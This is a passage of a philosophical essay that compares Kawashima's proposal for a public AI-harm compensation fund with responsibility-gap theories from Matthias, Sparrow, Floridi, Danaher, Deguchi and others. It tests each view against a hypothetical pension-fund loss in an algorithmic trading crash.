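Because Kawashima assigns responsibility to a party when its fault is clear, his scheme gives companies an incentive to keep poor records, which obscure their fault and may pass the cost to the public. The law could respond by presuming fault whenever a company cannot produce records it should have kept. The fund could also pay the victim immediately, investigate afterwards and recover the money from any wrongdoer it finds, as the government can after a hit-and-run. The company would then gain less from delay.

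The ministry's guide gives little help with the AI networks that concern Kawashima most, because the ministry kept its examples simple and left out open-source AI and cases where the developer, provider and user are three separate parties. Shirane and Yasuda expect advanced AI agents to need case-by-case treatment.

Anyone who set up the fund would also have to settle several questions that Kawashima leaves open:

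- How large a part must AI have played in the harm?
- Does the fund cover financial loss and damage to reputation, or only injury and death?
- How much does it pay, and can a victim who accepts the money still sue?
- Do foreign companies and volunteers who write open-source software pay into it?
- Which society pays when the connected systems, their owners and the victims are in different countries?

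## How his position compares with responsibility-gap arguments

Western philosophers have argued about responsibility gaps since 2004, but Kawashima seems to have worked out his position largely without them. The reference list of his 2019 talk includes neither Andreas Matthias, who introduced the term for learning machines, nor Robert Sparrow, who applied the idea to weapons. He does know Luciano Floridi's theory of information, and in his commentary on the 2021 Japanese edition of Floridi's *Information* he explains how spam filters and robot vacuum cleaners can count as agents without having minds. Kawashima does not make the comparisons below himself.

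In that commentary, Kawashima says a theory should be judged by how fruitful its consequences are, not by how popular or easy to follow it is. The consequences are easier to compare in a single case. Suppose a small pension fund loses a tenth of its savings because twenty firms' trading programs triggered one another, as in the crash of 2010. Each firm tested its program carefully, each program did what its owner wanted, and nobody broke a rule.

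### Losing control of the machine

Matthias (2004) assumes in *The Responsibility Gap* that people are responsible for a machine only if they know how it will behave and can control it. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer is responsible if it does not work as the manual promises, and the operator is responsible for ignoring the manual. This arrangement does not work for machines that learn. A programmer can read the rules of a traditional program and correct a bad one, but a neural network stores what it has learned as numbers that nobody can read as rules. A system that learns by trial and error while in use must also make some errors to learn. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

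Matthias could accept Kawashima's point that AI systems serve human purposes and still find a responsibility gap, since choosing a machine's goal does not give anyone control over how the machine pursues it. Kawashima's later work on AI networks adds that people can also lose control because programs react to one another. This could happen even if none of the twenty trading programs learned. Each programmer could know their own program's rules completely but would not know the other nineteen sets, so giving up learning machines would not have saved the pension fund.

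Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender, and considers who might be responsible for this war crime. The programmers could not predict what the aircraft would decide, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. The commanding officer sent the aircraft but did not choose the target. The aircraft cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it. Sparrow argues that fighting a just war requires someone who can fairly answer for the deaths, and concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

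Kawashima agrees with Sparrow that the machine cannot be responsible. But Sparrow treats the lack of a responsible person as a reason not to use the technology, while Kawashima wants compensation partly to keep the public willing to use it. Kawashima's conclusion is more reasonable for the pension fund, because few people would ban automated trading only because no one is to blame for some losses. Kawashima's own rule about decisions that weigh on human lives suggests that killing is different. If no officer can honestly take responsibility for a target the aircraft chose, the rule forbids leaving the choice to the aircraft, and compensating the soldiers' families would not make it acceptable.

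### Doubts about the gap

Daniel Tigard rejects the idea of a responsibility gap in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He follows the philosopher David Shoemaker in treating responsibility as several practices: tracing an act to someone's character, asking them for their reasons, and responding with anger and sanctions. If one practice does not suit a case, another may. Tigard thinks we can extend some of them to AI systems, for example by demanding an explanation of an output or by correcting and restricting the system. Kawashima would call that repairing a tool. The disagreement makes little difference to the pension fund. Under either view, it could demand reasons from the firms and restrictions on their programs, but it would still be short of money.

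Tatdanai Khomkhunsorn, a philosopher at Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok, also denies that AI creates a gap in culpability, but holds that all the responsibility lies with people. In *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI* (2025), Khomkhunsorn argues that Matthias demands too much control. Full and direct control is enough to make someone responsible, but so is the weaker control people have when they design a system to respond to human reasons, supervise it and can step in. If the system then does something morally unacceptable, one of them has failed at their job, whether as designer, manufacturer, operator or commander.

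Khomkhunsorn accepts that nobody is to blame for some harms. A driver who keeps to the speed limit may still hit a pedestrian who runs into the road. The driver did not intend the harm, was not negligent or reckless, and could not have prevented it. Khomkhunsorn calls this blameless harm, and argues that there is no responsibility gap in such a case because nobody deserves the blame that seems to be missing. Kawashima could accept this and add that the pedestrian's family still needs money.

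It is harder to say whether anyone is to blame for the pension fund's loss. Khomkhunsorn contrasts two drivers, one whose drink was secretly drugged and one who chose to drink alcohol. Neither has proper control at the moment of the crash, but the second could have foreseen the danger when he started drinking. Since 2010, every trading firm has known that programs can drive a market down within minutes. A firm that left out an obvious precaution, such as a limit on how fast its program could sell, is therefore like the driver who chose to drink, while a firm that took every reasonable precaution is like the one who was drugged. Khomkhunsorn leaves open how to distinguish negligence from blameless harm in practice, and Kawashima needs the same distinction to decide when society should pay.

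Others think the trouble is that too many people are responsible. In *AI and Responsibility*, Maximilian Kiener writes of an "abundance" of responsibility instead of a gap. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) reduces the AI problem to the older problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. It offers the alternative of accepting that a group can be responsible as a group. Kawashima's term "collective responsibility" sounds like that alternative, but he holds only that society owes the victim a debt, not that it is guilty, so he still has the problem of many hands. If Kiener is right and all twenty firms bear some responsibility, it also seems odd to make the public pay before asking the firms to share the cost.

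### Responsibility without fault

Floridi (2016) would hold the firms responsible first. In *Faultless Responsibility*, he considers networks of people and programs in which every action is morally neutral but the combined result is bad. This is almost exactly Kawashima's problem. Floridi proposes that everyone who helped cause the result should by default bear full moral responsibility for it, whatever they intended, although this default can be overridden in particular cases.

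Floridi takes part of the idea from the training of neural networks. When a network gives a wrong answer, the training method works backwards from the error and adjusts the connections that contributed to it. He wants to send responsibility back through a social network in a similar way, so that its members change what they do. He borrows from strict liability the principle that nobody has to prove fault. He also wants the rule to be common knowledge, meaning that all members know it and know that the others know it too. His aim is to improve the network rather than to find out who deserves punishment.

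Under Floridi's rule, each trading firm would have known in advance that it would share responsibility for a crash, which would have given it a reason to find out how its program behaves when others are selling. Kawashima's fund would give the firms a similar reason only if they paid for it through a levy that rose after every crash. Kawashima would still refuse to call a careful firm morally responsible, and with good reason, since the public may not notice that Floridi means responsibility without guilt.

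### The wish to punish

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, John Danaher (2016) argues that when something causes serious harm, people look for someone to blame and punish. As robots cause more of the harm, people will look to blame and punish the robots or the companies behind them. But robots cannot deserve punishment, and the companies often will not. Danaher calls this mismatch a retribution gap and thinks it is much harder to close than a gap in legal liability, which insurance or a fund can fill. He warns that the public may find scapegoats or lose trust in the law, but adds that opponents of retribution may see the gap as an opportunity.

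Kawashima wants to reserve blame for clear faults, but this does not answer Danaher, whose gap appears when nobody is at fault. Kawashima's rule offers some protection against scapegoating. Suppose the pension fund's angry members learn that a junior engineer updated one of the programs on the morning of the crash. The rule would protect the engineer unless the update was careless, because causing harm is not enough for blame. The members would still be angry, and because they could blame only someone at fault, they would have a reason to keep looking for a fault.

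How serious this problem becomes depends on how people react, which philosophy cannot settle. After an earthquake, families usually accept relief money without wanting to punish anyone. People may come to see a crash caused by trading programs they cannot see in the same way. Robots could be different, since Kawashima expects people to treat lifelike machines as persons. If a household robot with a face and a name injures a child, the parents may want somebody to punish even after a public fund compensates them.

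### Other Japanese proposals

Japanese scholars have also proposed alternatives to Kawashima's mixture of individual blame and public compensation. In *Transformation of the Concept of Responsibility in Human-Artifacts Networks*, Kiyotaka Naoe (2025) accepts that networks of people and artefacts create a responsibility gap. Naoe thinks the traditional idea of an autonomous individual, who can predict and control the consequences of an action, is inadequate for such networks, and suggests distributing responsibility unevenly across the network according to people's roles. In the pension case, the stock exchange might bear more responsibility than any of the firms because it sees all the orders and can halt trading. Kawashima keeps the traditional idea for clear faults and adds a fund for the cases it does not cover, whereas Naoe revises the idea itself so that people who have done nothing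 wrong can still be given duties.

Yasuo Deguchi, the Kyoto philosopher who writes about e-persons, departs much further from tradition. He sets out his "WE-turn" in *人とAIのあるべき関係* ("The Proper Relationship Between People and AI"), slides for Japan's communications ministry. He argues that nobody can perform any bodily action alone. Riding a bicycle takes a rider, the bicycle, its inventor and makers, roads, oxygen and gravity. He therefore says that the whole system, which he calls a "WE", performs the action.

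In Deguchi's view, every member of a WE, including its AI systems, has a moral duty to make it better. Animals, stones and present-day AI have no moral awareness, so their duty is only passive, and they fulfil it when others use them well. Human beings must also act well themselves, and future AI might have to as well. In the pension case, the firms, the exchange and the programs would all belong to the WE that caused the crash, but only the people could do anything about it.

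Deguchi even thinks people can punish an AI system. He would give AI a right not to be thrown away without a special reason. A system used to support a dictatorship, or one that treats humans as slaves, could lose this right, and people could then shut it down or scrap it. Deguchi counts the loss of the right as a punishment, so a machine doesn't have to feel pain to be punished. Sparrow, by contrast, assumes that punishment requires suffering. Kawashima's theory gives him a reason to side with Sparrow, since it implies that a machine has nothing that punishment could take away.

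Deguchi also rejects what he calls the master–slave model, in which AI exists only to serve human interests and values. Kawashima comes close to this model when he describes AI as a machine for human purposes, although he is explaining where its purposes come from, not arguing that humans should always come first.

Deguchi denies that a typhoon performs an action or that a WE is conscious, which rules out attributing his view to a Japanese habit of seeing spirits in objects. Kawashima, Naoe and Deguchi disagree about how far responsibility belongs to individuals, so none of them represents a Japanese position. On punishing machines, Kawashima is closer to Sparrow, who is Australian, than to Deguchi.

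### Who explains and who prevents the next crash

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that philosophers have concentrated too much on blame. They agree that AI can create a gap in culpability, because it gives people new excuses for the harm they do, but they identify three other gaps. A gap in moral accountability can arise when people cannot explain their actions to those affected, and a gap in public accountability when officials cannot explain their decisions to citizens or the courts. A gap in active responsibility can arise when the people who build and run a system do not recognise their duty to prevent harm or cannot fulfil it. They point out that these gaps can arise with systems that do not learn. They also criticise "solutionism", the belief that a single technical or legal tool can close all four gaps.

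None of the four gaps is about compensation, the subject of Kawashima's proposal. The table applies each view to the pension fund's loss, assuming all the firms were careful. The authors do not discuss this case, so the entries are inferences from their arguments. A dash means the argument does not settle the point.

| | Who deserves blame? | Who explains? | Who pays? | Who must prevent a repeat? |
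|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matthias | Nobody | – | – | – |
| Sparrow | Nobody | – | – | Users, by giving up the system if lives are at stake |
| Danaher | Nobody, but victims may want a culprit | – | Possibly insurers or a fund | – |
| Santoni de Sio and Mecacci | Possibly nobody | Firms and public authorities | – | Those who design, run and regulate the system |
| Tigard | Depends on the practice | Firms, perhaps with the programs' help | – | Firms, by correcting the programs |
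| Floridi | Nobody, but all the firms are responsible | – | – | All the firms |
| Khomkhunsorn | Nobody | Developers and operators | – | Developers and operators |
| Naoe | – | – | – | Members of the network, by role |
| Deguchi | – | – | – | The people in the "WE" |
| Kawashima | Nobody | Each firm, for its own part | Society | – |

Kawashima gives the clearest answer about payment, but his fund would close the compensation gap in this case only if it covered financial losses, and he has not settled whether it does.

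His scheme does less to provide an explanation. The pension fund could take the money and still ask what happened, but it would struggle to find someone who knows. A hospital patient can ask the hospital, but the fund has never dealt with the twenty firms. Each firm could truthfully reply that its program sold because prices were falling, and together these replies still wouldn't explain the crash.

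After the crash of 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission collected trading records from across the market. Their explanation, published nearly five months later, gave a central role to one very large sell order that a program had carried out without regard to price. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, saying his fake orders had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty to fraud and market manipulation the next year. A compensation fund with no power to demand records would have found neither the sell order nor Sarao. So in an AI network, Kawashima's scheme can close the compensation gap without closing the explanation gap. The explanation gap is smaller when a single system advises on a decision about someone's life, because a person must answer for that decision.

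That person may still have little to say. Khomkhunsorn thinks the most urgent gaps are in accountability and active responsibility, and attributes them to the psychology of working with machines. People who use a reliable system tend to stop checking it, lose the skill to catch its errors and no longer see its results as their own. A court can still blame them for carelessness, but Khomkhunsorn argues that a rule imposed from outside cannot make them feel responsible, a criticism that could also be made of Kawashima's rule.

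Khomkhunsorn proposes better ethics training, but the evidence for it is limited. In one study, five groups of computer science students used a step-by-step method for ethical decisions while designing a product. They paid more attention to transparency and responsibility, but the study suggested that the method alone might not give them lasting motivation.

Philosophers have often neglected the task of preventing a repeat of a crash, which is different from explaining why it happened. In *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Eva Buddeberg (2026) observes that the debate about AI concentrates on who did something and who is liable, and to some extent on the duty to justify one's actions, but pays less attention to the duty of care. Kawashima wants to blame developers for clear faults, but when a crash involves no fault, this gives nobody the task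 of preventing another.

In June 2010, before American regulators had finished their investigation, the Securities and Exchange Commission approved rules requiring exchanges to pause trading in certain large companies' shares if the price moved by ten per cent within five minutes. The exchanges did not have to be at fault to be given this duty. Kawashima could add similar duties to his scheme without changing his view of blame, and Naoe's idea of distributing responsibility by role offers a way to decide who should have them.
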